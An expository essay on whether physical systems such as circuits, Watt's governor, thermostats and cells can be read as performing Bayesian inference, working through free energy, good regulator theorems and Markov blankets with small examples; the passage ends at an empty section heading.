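# Reading physical systems as performing inference: interpretation and mechanism

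## What does it mean to say that a physical system performs inference?

Inference is the estimation of something unobserved from something observed. A doctor infers an infection from a fever, and a pollster infers public opinion from a thousand phone calls. Scientists also say that physical systems perform inference, including the visual system, single cells and, in the most ambitious version of the claim, anything that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings. In principle, equations of motion can describe all of these systems without reference to estimates, so it isn't obvious what the word "inference" adds.

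The modern idea comes from Hermann von Helmholtz, the nineteenth-century physicist and physiologist, although Cavanagh (2025), in *Unconscious Inference*, notes that Ibn al-Haytham preceded him by over 800 years. Helmholtz noticed that signals from the retina can differ only in hue, intensity and position, yet people see depth and solid objects. *Predictions not commands*, a paper on how the brain controls movement, recounts his conclusion that the brain must unconsciously infer the causes of the image. The Bayesian brain hypothesis later expressed this in terms of probability, and the neuroscientist Karl Friston extended it into the free energy principle. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle*, trace the principle from a 2006 argument about living things, especially brains, to the later, more general claim that any self-organising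 system with a suitable statistical boundary "can be construed as" inferring the hidden state of its environment. Much of the dispute over the principle is about what the phrase "can be construed as" commits its users to.

### A river gauge and Bayes' rule

Suppose a river's level differs from its typical level by x decimetres. Nobody can see x directly, but long experience suggests that it follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0, 1). This means the river is usually within one decimetre of its typical level and seldom more than two away. A gauge gives a measurement s, which is x plus an error caused by waves. The error also has mean 0 and variance 1. If the gauge shows 2, what should one believe about x?

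Bayes' rule gives the answer. It starts from the prior, p(x), which is the probability of each level before anyone looks at the gauge. It multiplies this by the likelihood, p(s|x), the probability of getting this measurement if the level were x. The result, after rescaling, is the posterior, the probability of each level in the light of the measurement:

p(x|s) = p(s|x) p(x) / p(s)

The numerator is the joint probability of x and s. A joint distribution over hidden causes and the observations they produce is called a generative model, because one can generate imaginary data from it by drawing a level and then drawing a measurement given that level. The denominator, p(s), is the probability of the measurement averaged over every possible level.

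For the river, the prior contributes a factor exp(−x²/2) and the likelihood a factor exp(−(s − x)²/2), leaving out constants. Multiplying them and completing the square gives

exp(−x²/2) · exp(−(s − x)²/2) = exp(−(x − s/2)²) · exp(−s²/4)

The first factor on the right has the shape of a normal distribution with mean s/2 and variance 1/2, so the posterior is N(s/2, 1/2). A measurement of 2 gives a best estimate of 1, halfway between the gauge reading and the value expected from past experience, because the two are equally reliable. The measurement also halves the variance.

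The other factor does not involve x. Up to a constant it is p(s), and its negative logarithm, −ln p(s), is the surprisal of the measurement. Here the surprisal is ½ ln(4π) + s²/4, or about 2.27 nats for s = 2 (nats are the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits). Buckley, Kim and colleagues (2017) warn in *The free energy principle for action and perception* against confusing surprisal with the feeling of surprise, since it only measures how atypical an observation is. Surprisal also depends on the model. A measurement of 6 has a surprisal of 10.27 nats under the model above, but only 3.87 if the model gives the river's level a variance of 9.

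### Variational free energy

For the river, one line of algebra produces the posterior. Most problems are less kind. Computing p(s) means summing over every possible cause, and Buckley and colleagues point out that the number of calculations can grow exponentially with the number of states. Variational inference avoids the sum. One picks a manageable family of candidate beliefs q(x), say all normal distributions, and adjusts q to make a single score as low as possible. The score is the variational free energy:

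F = ∫ q(x) ln [ q(x) / p(x, s) ] dx

Computing F takes only the candidate belief, the generative model and the measurement. The posterior does not appear in it. But p(x, s) equals p(x|s) times p(s), and substituting that into the formula splits F in two:

F = −ln p(s) + KL( q(x) ‖ p(x|s) )

The first term is the surprisal. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same and positive otherwise. So F can never be less than the surprisal. Since the surprisal does not depend on q, changing the belief q lowers F only if it brings q closer to the posterior. This lets the method approach the posterior without ever computing it.

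Take the belief about the river to be N(m, 1/2), with the mean m free to move. The divergence from the posterior is then (m − s/2)², and

F = (m − s/2)² + surprisal of s

For s = 2, F falls from about 3.27 nats at m = 0 to 2.27 at m = 1. No change of belief can lower it further. A living thing could do so only by changing the input, and this is where the free energy principle introduces action.

Free energy in this sense doesn't involve heat or work. It is named for its formal resemblance to thermodynamic free energy, which Helmholtz also introduced but never connected with his theory of perception. According to *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution*, Dayan, Hinton, Neal and Zemel first made that connection, in a neural network they called the Helmholtz machine.

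### The same equation in a circuit

So far the estimating has been arithmetic on paper. To get to a physical system one needs the idea of a dynamical system, which is a set of possible states together with a rule that says how the state changes over time. A simple rule for m is to slide downhill on F, at a speed proportional to the slope. The slope is 2(m − s/2), and with a rate of 1/2 the rule becomes

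dm/dt = −m + s/2

Starting from m = 0 with s = 2, the estimate reaches 0.63 after one unit of time and 0.95 after three, when F is within 0.003 nats of its minimum.

Now connect the gauge, which puts out s volts, to a capacitor through a resistor. Connect the same capacitor to ground through a second, equal resistor, so that charge leaks away. The voltage V on the capacitor changes according to the current flowing in minus the current leaking out:

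C dV/dt = (s − V)/R − V/R

If time is measured in units of RC/2, this becomes dV/dt = −V + s/2, which is the equation for m with V in place of m. With unequal resistors, the capacitor's voltage settles at s · R_leak/(R_in + R_leak), and with unequal variances, the posterior mean is s · (prior variance)/(noise variance + prior variance). The leak resistance therefore corresponds to the prior variance, and the input resistance to the noise variance.

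A real circuit also has thermal noise, so the rule fixes only the probabilities of the next state. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) starts from a general equation of this sort, the Langevin equation, in which the rate of change is a regular flow plus random fluctuations. There are now two probability distributions, which are easy to confuse. The first is the distribution of the circuit's voltage. If someone built a thousand noisy copies of the circuit and fed each of them 2 volts, their voltages would scatter around 1, and a voltmeter could measure that scatter. The second is the belief N(m, 1/2), which is about the river. An observer attaches one such belief to each voltage.

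### Three things one might mean

Someone who says that the circuit infers the level of the river could be making any of three claims, which differ greatly in strength.

The weakest claim is that one can write the circuit's dynamics as inference. This availability claim asserts only that an inferential reading is available, meaning a description that treats the states as beliefs and the changes of state as belief updates. It is plainly true of the circuit, but the reading needed a generative model and a mapping from voltages to beliefs, and nobody will find either by taking the circuit apart. Buckley and colleagues make the same point about brains when they say that free energy is not a directly measurable physical quantity, because "it depends on an interpretation of brain variables".

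The ingredients are not unique either. Suppose the river's level and the gauge's error both have variance 4 instead of 1. The posterior becomes N(s/2, 2), the divergence becomes (m − s/2)²/4, and descent at rate 2 again gives dm/dt = −m + s/2. So the same circuit can be interpreted as holding a confident belief or a much vaguer one, and measuring its voltages cannot settle which. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, find that, in general, a system may have several such interpretations and its dynamics do not determine which is correct. They leave open whether wider facts might, such as what a designer intended or what evolution selected for. Their framework also doesn't require the beliefs to be true. One could replace the gauge with a radio and still consistently describe the voltage as a belief about the river, though a badly mistaken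 one.

A stronger claim is that treating the system as an inferrer predicts its behaviour well. This prediction claim is close to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of ascribing beliefs and goals to a system and checking whether the resulting predictions are correct. Virgo and colleagues say their approach has something in common with it. The claim can fail if the generative model is fixed in advance, and it does fail for the circuit. Suppose the waves get rougher and the gauge's error variance rises from 1 to 3. A good estimator would give the gauge less weight and settle at s/4, but the circuit keeps settling at s/2 until somebody replaces the input resistor with one three times as large. Or suppose the gauge reads 2 and then 0 while the river stays at the same level. Bayes' rule combines the two measurements into an estimate of 2/3, but the capacitor, given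 time to settle, ends at 0 regardless of the first reading.

One can always revise the reading to fit the circuit, perhaps by saying that the circuit "assumes" that the waves never change and that the river takes a fresh level before each measurement. These revisions preserve the availability claim, but they came from the circuit equation, and nobody could have found them by asking what a good estimator would do.

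The strategy has more to offer in an example from Bogacz (2017), *A tutorial on the free-energy framework for modelling perception and learning*, in which a simple animal judges the size of a piece of food from the light it reflects. The animal expects a size of 3, the average light intensity is the square of the size, both variances are 1, and the light receptor registers 2. The estimate settles at about 1.6. Bogacz also gives the model a rule that adjusts its noise variance towards the average squared error of its predictions, so a lasting increase in noise should eventually make it rely less on the light. Thinking about good estimation lets you predict how this animal's behaviour will shift when conditions change, although the animal is invented and Bogacz designed it to behave this way.

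The strongest claim, the mechanism claim, is that parts of the system carry the quantities of an inference and that those quantities cause what the system does. Bogacz's model is again a useful comparison because it comes with a proposed network of neuron-like nodes. One node holds the estimate, a second holds the error relative to the prior expectation, and a third holds the error relative to the input. The connection strengths store the prior mean and the variances. When set up for the river problem, this network settles at s/2, as the circuit does. But the network's errors take time to build up, and with s = 2 its estimate, starting from rest at zero, overshoots to about 1.3 before settling at 1, whereas the capacitor's voltage climbs steadily and never passes 1. Two systems can therefore reach the same answer in different ways, and a mechanism claim is partly about how a system reaches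 its answer.

The circuit meets this standard better than one might expect. Its voltage is a reasonable candidate for carrying the mean, because cutting the leak resistor sends the voltage to s, as should happen to an estimator that has lost its prior. But no varying quantity in the circuit carries the uncertainty, and nothing uses the estimate. If one added a relay that opens a sluice gate whenever the voltage passes 1.5, the voltage would at least cause something that depends on its standing for the river's level. The gate would still open at the same voltage whether the belief attached to that voltage was sharp or vague, so the variance would still exist only in the observer's description.

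### Why people confuse them

The obvious reason is that all three claims use the same formula. F is a function of the voltage whether it guides the system or only appears in a description of it. The vocabulary makes matters worse. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (Kenny, 2026) observes that neuroscientists have settled on reading probabilities as degrees of belief, so people working on active inference (the application of Friston's ideas to action) use "belief" and "probability distribution" interchangeably. A sentence such as "the internal states encode beliefs about the environment" may then mean only that some function maps states to distributions, though to most readers it will sound like a discovery about what goes on inside the system.

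Proponents of the free energy principle often acknowledge this difference. Ramstead (2024), in *The Free Energy Principle*, defines it as a mathematical principle describing how interacting things change over time, a definition that mentions neither brains nor beliefs. Friston and colleagues compare it to Hamilton's principle of least action, which is a general way of writing the laws of motion but is not enough on its own to work out how to throw a ball. In their view, the principle is not itself a falsifiable theory of how things behave, and getting one requires committing to a specific generative model. That is roughly the difference between the availability claim and the prediction claim. Yet the same paper describes its result as "a physics of sentience", which readers could reasonably take as a statement about mechanism.

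The slide from a prediction claim to a mechanism claim can also start from experiments. *The Bayesian brain* (2004), a review of how neurons might handle uncertainty, cites growing evidence that human perceptual judgments are close to the best that Bayes' rule allows, and says this leads to the hypothesis that the brain represents sensory information as probability distributions. The evidence bears directly on the prediction claim, but the hypothesis is a mechanism claim, which good judgments support only to the extent that no simpler arrangement would have produced them. Two resistors and a capacitor, for example, produce the optimal estimate of the river's level as long as the waves stay the same. Finding out whether a brain does something more requires examining its neurons as well as its judgments.

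The free energy principle does not by itself establish Helmholtz's view that perception is inference. Friston holds that the two go naturally together, but *The anticipating brain is not a scientist* argues that they are conceptually independent. On its account, one can explain how the principle applies to an organism through the organism's dynamic coupling with its environment, without supposing that its brain tests hypotheses as a scientist would.

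## Does anything that controls its surroundings need a model of them?

A steam engine speeds up when its load gets lighter and slows down when the load gets heavier, which is a problem if the engine drives a mill. James Watt dealt with this by borrowing the centrifugal governor from windmills. The engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle, and two hinged arms with metal balls on their ends hang from it. When the spindle spins faster, the arms swing outwards and up. A linkage connects them to the steam valve, so rising arms close the valve and falling arms open it. An engine that runs too fast therefore cuts its own steam supply and slows down.

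Researchers in cybernetics and control theory have claimed that any successful regulator must have, or be, a model of what it regulates. The governor is a difficult case for this claim because it seems to consist only of moving metal parts.

Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, give the standard equations. If θ is the angle of the arms from the vertical and ω is the speed of the flywheel, then

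I dω/dt = k cos θ − G

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² sin θ cos θ − (g/l) sin θ − (b/m) dθ/dt

In the first equation, I is the flywheel's inertia. The steam's push works against the load G and weakens as the arms rise. In the second equation, the spinning throws the balls outwards, gravity pulls them back and friction damps the swing. The other letters are constants, such as the gear ratio n and the arm length l.

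Setting the rates of change to zero gives the steady state, with cos θ₀ = G/k and ω₀² = g/(n² l cos θ₀). The steady speed is therefore proportional to 1/√G, so the governor doesn't hold the speed perfectly constant. If the load goes up by 10%, the engine settles at a speed nearly 5% lower.

### Do the arms represent the engine's speed?

In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder proposed Watt's steam-engine governor as an example of how minds might work without computing. He contrasted it with an imaginary computational governor, which measures the flywheel's speed, compares it with the desired speed, measures the steam pressure, calculates how far to move the valve, moves it and starts again. Watt's governor goes through no such steps. Van Gelder also denied that it represents anything. In his view, even the angle of its arms does not represent the engine's speed.

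*Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (Bechtel, 1998) reviews van Gelder's reasons for denying that the governor's arms represent engine speed. Standard explanations of the governor never mention representations. Van Gelder also argued that a correlation between arm angle and engine speed wouldn't be enough for representation, and that the correlation is poor anyway because the arms lag behind the engine except at equilibrium. His deepest reason was that arm angle and engine speed continuously determine each other, a relationship he thought too subtle for the concept of representation to capture.

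Bechtel replies that the angle of the arms stands in for the flywheel's speed because of how the valve's linkage uses it. The speed can't move the valve directly, so Watt added the arms to convert the speed into an angle that the linkage can use. The angle lags behind the speed, so it is slightly wrong some of the time, but any account of representation has to allow for error. Bechtel also sees no reason why one thing can't stand in for another while affecting it.

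Bechtel seems right that the angle of the governor's arms stands in for the engine's speed. If someone locked the arms at one angle, the valve would stop responding to the engine, so the angle both represents the speed and controls the valve by representing it. This is part of what a mechanism claim requires. But standing in for a speed is much less than making an inference about it, and Bechtel's account doesn't need the governor to have a prior, a likelihood or any degree of uncertainty.

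### The governor as active inference

Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg set out to supply those missing ingredients. They treat the governor as an agent that observes the angle of its arms and acts to keep that angle where it expects it to be. Its generative model has two lines:

θ = x + z

x′ = −α(x − θ₀) + w

Here x is a hidden state of the engine, x′ is its rate of change, and z and w are normally distributed noise. In words, the agent expects its observations to reflect x with some error, and expects x to return to θ₀ at a rate α. Write μ for the agent's estimate of x, and π_z and π_w for the precisions of the two noise terms (precision is one divided by variance). The free energy is then approximately

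F = ½ [ π_z(θ − μ)² + π_w(μ′ + α(μ − θ₀))² − ln(π_z π_w) ]

The agent can lower F by changing μ, which counts as perception, or by changing θ through its action a, which counts as control. The action follows the slope of F:

da/dt = −k_a · (∂θ/∂a) · π_z · (θ − μ)

where k_a is a learning rate. To get from here to a steam engine, Baltieri and colleagues make two assumptions. They let α be very large, so that the second term in F dominates and μ goes almost instantly to θ₀. They also choose the constants, with π_z = k/I, k_a = 1 and ∂θ/∂a = sin θ₀. The result is

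da/dt = −(k/I) sin θ₀ · (θ − θ₀)

This is the equation for the engine's speed near its steady state, if we treat the action as the change in speed. So the standard example of a system without representations can be described as active inference.

The assumptions remove most of what makes the description sound like inference, though. With α so large, observations of the arms never move the estimate μ away from θ₀. The choice of π_z is also odd. It makes the precision of the governor's measurements depend on the flywheel's inertia, so fitting a heavier flywheel would count as making the measurements noisier, even though the arms haven't changed. As with the variances for the river circuit, other choices are possible. One could equally set the precision to 1 and move k/I into the learning rate.

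The expected angle θ₀ depends on the load. When somebody connects another machine to the engine, the agent's expectation has to change, but the governor has no separate way of sensing the load, so the person writing the equations makes the change.

Baltieri and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They think it would be a "category mistake" to look for this generative model inside the governor, because the noise terms and the large α express an observer's uncertainty and assumptions. They compare it to explaining Coulomb's law by having an electron calculate its distance from another electron and then work out the force. They also point out that the roles could be swapped, with the engine treated as an agent that controls its observations of the governor. In their view, the predictions belong to whoever describes the system. They still think the description is useful, mainly as a common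 language for control theory, psychology and neuroscience.

So their paper only partly rebuts van Gelder. They show that a dynamical system like the governor can be read as performing inference, but they agree with him that the governor contains no such model.

*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) distinguishes being a model from having one. On this view, the governor is a model of its environment from the perspective of an external observer, whereas a brain that implements a generative model and uses it to reduce prediction errors has a model. The commentary also proposes that the hypothesis that a system has a model is warranted if it leads to testable predictions that nobody would have made without it. The reading of the governor doesn't meet this standard, because the constants in that reading came from the engine's equations.

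### What Conant and Ashby proved

The best-known argument that regulators need models is a theorem in Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). In their setup, the system to be regulated produces an event s, with known frequencies, and the regulator produces an event r. Together, s and r determine an outcome z. Regulation succeeds when the entropy of the outcomes, a measure of how much they vary, is as low as possible. Conant and Ashby proved that in the simplest optimal regulator, r is a function of s, r = h(s).

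The proof is short. Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes responds to the same s with two actions that lead to different outcomes. Shifting a little probability from one action to the other, in whichever direction makes the outcomes' probabilities more unequal, would lower the entropy, so the regulator can't have been optimal. So all the actions an optimal regulator takes in response to s lead to the same outcome, and it can keep any one of them and drop the others without changing the outcome.

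Suppose a heater has to keep a room at a steady temperature. The best setting is high on cold days, low on mild days, and off on hot days. The setting is then a function of the weather, which is why Conant and Ashby call it a model of the weather.

This result is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. If the room has two identical heaters and the regulator picks one at random each day, it regulates just as well, but its action is no longer a function of the weather. Conant and Ashby call such regulators unnecessarily complex, so their theorem covers only some good regulators. The function h can also be constant. If closed shutters keep the room at the same temperature in any weather, the best regulator leaves them closed all year, and its "model" of the weather doesn't distinguish snow from sunshine. And since entropy measures only variation, a regulator that holds the room at a steady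 50 degrees counts as perfect even if that is the wrong temperature.

Conant and Ashby also had a more sophisticated kind of regulator in mind than Watt's governor, which reacts only after the speed has changed. They considered this method, called error control, primitive. If you blow icy air at a cow, its brain temperature rises without first falling, because its skin detects the cold and its body responds before its brain cools. They concluded that the brain, as a regulator for survival, must model its environment. But their theorem establishes only a function from events to actions, which the shutters also have.

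### The internal model principle

Control theory has a more demanding result, the internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham published in 1976. Suppose a pump has to keep the water level in a dock constant while the tide leaks in and out, and for simplicity the tide repeats every twelve hours. The controller can measure only the level in the dock. If it works perfectly, the level never changes and the controller has nothing to react to, yet the pump has to keep changing its rate as the tide rises and falls. The rhythm must therefore come from inside the controller, for example from a twelve-hour timer that runs by itself and needs correcting only when the level drifts.

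Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, reconstruct an abstract version of the principle from four assumptions:

1. An environment (the tide) runs by itself and disturbs a plant (the dock), which a controller acts on.
2. Wherever the whole system starts, it eventually reaches the target states and stays there.
3. Once it is there, the controller's changes of state no longer depend on the plant.
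4. Each state of the environment then occurs with exactly one state of the whole system.

If all four assumptions hold, there is a function from states of the environment to states of the controller that is consistent with how both change over time. Letting the tide run for an hour and then looking up the matching state of the timer gives the same answer as looking up the state first and then letting the timer run for an hour. Without the fourth assumption, the controller still models something, but it models the whole system, including itself.

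Baltieri and colleagues consider the last two assumptions strong. The third fails for a controller that must keep reacting to noise to stay within a margin of error, as many real controllers must. They find the fourth hard to motivate.

The Watt governor falls outside the principle in a different way, by regulating imperfectly. To return to exactly the same speed under any steady load, the engine would need something that keeps the valve further open after the error has disappeared. Watt's linkage can't do this, because each resting angle of the arms corresponds to one valve opening and one speed. Because the governor has no internal model of this kind, the engine loses nearly 5% of its speed under a 10% heavier load.

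The 2025 paper then uses the function in reverse. If the environment's state is the hour on a 24-hour clock and the timer points to 3, the hour could be 3:00 or 15:00, and one can treat the set {3:00, 15:00} as the timer's belief. An hour later the timer points to 4 and its belief is {4:00, 16:00}, as it should be. Such beliefs are possibilistic, meaning they rule possibilities in or out without giving them probabilities. Baltieri and colleagues prove that every model in the sense of the internal model principle yields a consistent interpretation of the controller as doing Bayesian filtering, the updating of beliefs about something that changes.

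The timer's filtering is strange because observations don't change the beliefs, and the beliefs that belong to different states never overlap. If inference means estimating something unobserved from something observed, the timer does only half of it, because it estimates something unobserved without using observations.

### A theorem for every good regulator

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) drops the extra assumptions by changing what "model" means. Under its definition, a regulator has a model if an observer can assign beliefs to the regulator's states that change as beliefs should, even if the regulator doesn't behave like a simplified copy of its environment.

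A toy thermostat with two states, on and off, illustrates the argument. The room's temperature is always a whole number of degrees. Each minute the room gets one degree warmer if the thermostat is on and one degree cooler if it is off. A sensor then reads "cold" at 19 degrees or below, "middle" at 20 and "warm" at 21 or above. A cold reading turns the thermostat on, a warm reading turns it off and a middle reading leaves its state unchanged.

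The first part of the definition is the good set G, which contains the combinations of regulator state and environment state that count as success. For the thermostat, let G contain every combination with a temperature from 19 to 21. Because G can restrict the regulator's own state, the definition also covers an animal that regulates its own body.

Being in the good set now doesn't guarantee staying there. If the thermostat is on at 21 degrees, the next temperature is 22. So Virgo and colleagues define a regulating set R, a non-empty part of G that is forward-closed, meaning that a system which starts in R is still in R at the next step, and therefore forever. The thermostat has one, and the system goes round it in a circle:

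(on, 19) → (on, 20) → (off, 21) → (off, 20) → (on, 19)

A good regulator is one for which such a set exists.

Next comes the belief map. For each state x of the regulator, it collects the environment states y that occur with x in R:

ψ(x) = { y : (x, y) is in R }

For the thermostat, ψ(on) = {19, 20} and ψ(off) = {20, 21}. When the thermostat is on, an observer can describe it as believing that the temperature is 19 or 20.

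A belief map is consistent if, for every state and every reading, the updated belief includes everything that is still possible. Someone who knew that the temperature was 19 or 20 and turned on the heating would expect 20 or 21. A middle reading would leave only 20. The thermostat stays on after that reading, and ψ(on) includes 20. It also includes 19, so the thermostat's belief is vaguer than it could be, but the definition allows forgetting. A warm reading would leave only 21. The thermostat switches to off after that reading, and ψ(off) includes 21.

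The central lemma is that R is forward-closed if and only if ψ is consistent. To see why, write x′ and y′ for the next states of the regulator and the environment. Forward-closed means:

whenever (x, y) is in R, (x′, y′) is in R.

By the definition of ψ, "(x, y) is in R" and "y is in ψ(x)" are the same statement, so this becomes:

whenever y is in ψ(x), y′ is in ψ(x′).

If the old belief allowed the true state, the new belief allows the next true state. This holds for every y that the old belief allowed, so the new belief covers everything compatible with the old belief, the action and the reading, as consistency requires.

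Goals work in the same way. Let φ(x) be the set of environment states that occur with x in G. Then R lies inside G exactly when ψ(x) lies inside φ(x) for every x. An observer can describe this as the regulator always believing that its goal is met. Every good regulator can therefore be interpreted as an agent with a model of its environment, consistent beliefs about it and actions that suit those beliefs, and the converse also holds. The proof covers deterministic systems that change in discrete steps, and Virgo and colleagues say it isn't obvious how to extend it to noisy systems.

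### The doorstop and the detective

A doorstop has a single, unchanging state and is good at holding doors open, so the theorem applies to it. Its one state can correspond to only one belief, the whole of R, which means that the world is somewhere in R. This belief remains correct over time because R is forward-closed.

Virgo and colleagues raise this example themselves and call the interpretation trivial. They contrast it with a detective who looks for clues, talks to witnesses and rules out suspects. Under the theorem, the detective also has a model, but the detective's beliefs change with new findings because the detective's internal state and the environment keep affecting each other. They expect most interesting systems to fall between the two. They also reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers might as well start by building a model, because some good regulators are as simple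 as a doorstop.

Virgo and colleagues place the model partly in the observer because there is no model until an observer decides which part of the world is the agent, what it is trying to do and which regulating set to use. In the thermostat example, if another observer is content with any temperature from 17 to 23, the largest regulating set is bigger, and ψ(on) becomes {17, 18, 19, 20, 21, 22}. The belief is now much vaguer, although the thermostat and the room are the same as before. The choice isn't arbitrary, however. Virgo and colleagues insist that the patterns in the dynamics that make an interpretation possible are real, and no observer can find a regulating set where there isn't one.

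Even a doorstop satisfies the theorem, which on its own shows only that a regulator can be interpreted as having beliefs about its environment. The belief map divides the regulating set into slices, one for each state of the regulator. To find the regulating set, you must already know how the regulator and its environment behave together, so the beliefs can't predict anything that the dynamics didn't. The thermostat has a switch but doesn't store the set {19, 20} anywhere.

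Adding a condition on the task gives a stronger result. Suppose the goal concerns only the environment, and the regulator has the same belief B in every state that occurs in R. Then from any environment state in B, each action the regulator takes leads back into B, so it could repeat any one of those actions forever and still meet the goal. If no constant action can meet the goal, then, the regulator must have at least two states with different beliefs. A thermostat's task is an example, because the room leaves the good range if the heating is always on or always off. A doorstop cannot do this task because it always does the same thing. Success at such a task guarantees some difference in belief, though the difference may be tiny and may come from a timer instead of a sensor.

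The governor is on the thermostat's side of this line, provided the engine's load varies so much that no fixed valve opening would keep the speed within the permitted range. If we divide time into short steps and count any speed within that range as good, each state of the arms goes with a set of possible engine speeds. This preserves Bechtel's point that the arms stand in for the speed. It also makes use of van Gelder's objection about the lag. When the arms lag, the same angle can occur with several speeds, so the belief about the speed has to be wide enough to include them all. But that width is a feature of the set R, and the valve responds only to the angle.

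Virgo and colleagues arrived at their theorem partly by trying to understand Friston's 2019 version of the free energy principle without its approximations and technical assumptions. The counterpart to ψ in that version is the synchronisation map, which links the average internal state of a system to the average state of its surroundings. This map comes from a steady state roughly as ψ comes from a forward-closed set. They don't know whether the two results are related in any precise way.

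## How does the free energy principle turn dynamics into inference, and does the derivation hold?

Friston intends the free energy principle for noisy, continuously changing systems, such as cells and brains, which the good regulator theorem leaves out. The derivation begins with equations of motion and ends with the claim that a system's internal states look as if they were descending a variational free energy. Friston gave the best-known early version in 2013, in *Life as we know it*, and he and his collaborators have since changed several steps, often in reply to critics. Da Costa (2023), in *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience*, recalls realising as a student that the principle was "a physicist's intuition" without rigorous mathematical foundations. He then spent his doctorate, partly under Friston, trying to supply them.

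It is easier to see what each step does, and where critics think it fails, in a system small enough to solve by hand.

### A courtyard, a wall and a room

Picture a small enclosed courtyard with a room next to it and a wall between them. Let η be the temperature of the courtyard, b that of the wall and μ that of the room, each in degrees above its typical value, and measure time in hours. Heat flows between neighbours. The courtyard also loses heat to the sky, and the room loses heat to the rest of the house. Random draughts disturb all three. With convenient constants, the equations are

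dη/dt = −2η + b + noise

db/dt = η − 2b + μ + noise

dμ/dt = b − 2μ + noise

The courtyard is the external state, the room is the internal state and the wall is the boundary between them. These are Langevin equations, and f denotes their regular flow. The noise is white, meaning it is normally distributed and independent from one moment to the next. In the general theory, a matrix Γ gives the strengths of the noise. Here the noise is equally strong everywhere (√2 dW in the usual notation), and Γ is the identity matrix.

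### A steady state

If you followed many copies of this building, the temperatures in each copy would keep moving, but after a while the spread of temperatures across the copies would stop changing. That spread is the steady state. For these equations it is a normal distribution with surprisal

ℑ = η² + b² + μ² − ηb − bμ + constant

The wall's temperature has variance 1, the courtyard and room temperatures each have variance 3/4, and the correlation between the courtyard and room temperatures is 1/3.

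A building in a stable climate plausibly has a steady state, but an animal grows, ages and dies, so it can have one only approximately and for a limited time. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (Friston and colleagues) requires only that the distribution stay constant over the timescale on which the thing exists. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues, 2023) concedes that the steady-state assumption makes the principle less general, and that researchers still disagree about how much less.

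### Downhill and around

Once there is a steady state, one can rewrite the flow in terms of it:

f = −Γ∇ℑ + Q∇ℑ

The symbol ∇ℑ stands for the slope of the surprisal in each direction. The term with Γ is the dissipative flow, which runs down this slope towards more probable states and offsets the spreading caused by noise. The term with Q is the solenoidal flow. Q is an antisymmetric matrix (swapping its rows and columns reverses every sign), so this flow runs along lines of equal probability. When water goes down a drain, its inward motion is like the dissipative flow and its circling is like the solenoidal flow.

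In the building, the slope of ℑ in the room's direction is 2μ − b and the room's flow is b − 2μ, so the room's temperature moves directly down that slope. The same is true of the wall and the courtyard, so Q is zero. A film of these temperatures would look equally plausible run backwards. That isn't true of a heartbeat or breathing, so a theory of living things must include the solenoidal flow.

Now change the building slightly. Somebody keeps the room at exactly its typical temperature and tapes a small thermometer to the wall. The thermometer gains heat from the wall and loses heat to the air in the room, but it is too small to warm the wall noticeably. If μ now stands for the thermometer's reading, its equation is the same as the room's was, and only the wall's equation changes:

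db/dt = η − 2b + noise

This time Q is nonzero, with an entry of size 4/15 between the thermometer and the wall and one of size 1/15 between the thermometer and the courtyard, even though the thermometer and the courtyard never act on each other directly.

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021) raised an early objection to this step in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*. Friston's formula treated Q and Γ as constant, which is exact for linear systems like the building but generally only approximate for nonlinear ones. Later versions let Q vary and add a correction term, which seems to resolve the objection.

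### Two definitions of a boundary

The next step divides the states into four groups. External states lie outside the system and internal states lie inside it. Sensory and active states lie between them. Internal states do not influence sensory states, external states do not influence active states, and internal and external states do not directly influence each other. In a single-celled organism, Friston and his collaborators treat the surface of the membrane as sensory and the protein filaments beneath it as active.

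Sensory and active states together are supposed to form a Markov blanket. In statistics, this is a set of variables that makes two others independent once you know its values:

p(η, μ | b) = p(η | b) p(μ | b)

The fourfold division describes which states influence which, whereas this equation describes what you can learn about some states from others. In 2013 Friston presented the pattern of influences as a formal statement of the blanket, but Biehl and colleagues proved that neither the pattern nor the equation implies the other. In one of their four-variable systems, every permitted influence has strength −2/3 and every forbidden one is absent, yet the internal and external states remain dependent given the blanket. In another, the permitted influences have strength −1/2 and all the forbidden ones are present at about −0.08, yet the internal and external states are independent given the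 blanket.

The building is an even smaller example. With the room in place, ℑ contains no product of η and μ, so the probability splits into two factors once b is fixed. At any given wall temperature b, the courtyard and room temperatures each have mean b/2 and variance 1/2, and knowing one gives no further information about the other.

With the thermometer in place, the wall's variance in the steady state is 2/3. Its covariance is 1/3 with the courtyard and 1/5 with the thermometer, and the covariance between courtyard and thermometer is 2/15. The covariance that remains once you know the wall's temperature is therefore

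2/15 − (1/3 × 1/5)/(2/3) = 2/15 − 1/10 = 1/30

The correlation is only about 0.06, but a Markov blanket requires it to be zero. And the thermometer is the case that fits the fourfold division, since its wall is a sensory state: the wall affects the inside, but the inside does not affect the wall.

The dependence appears because the thermometer lags behind the wall. If the wall is at its typical temperature but the thermometer reads unusually high, the wall was probably warmer a little while ago. A warm courtyard may have warmed it, and the courtyard is probably still warm. With the room there is a second effect, because a warm room could have heated the wall by itself, which makes a warm courtyard less likely. In the original building the two effects cancel exactly. If the wall responded to the room half as strongly, a covariance of about 0.016 would remain. If it responded twice as strongly,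 the covariance would be about −0.028.

The thermometer fails the test because its internal state retains information about the past. If internal and external states are independent given the present state of the blanket, the internal states can carry no information about the external ones beyond what the blanket carries at that moment. This is an odd condition to place on a system that is supposed to be performing inference, because estimators usually store past measurements to provide more information than the latest measurement alone.

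### Excluding the awkward couplings

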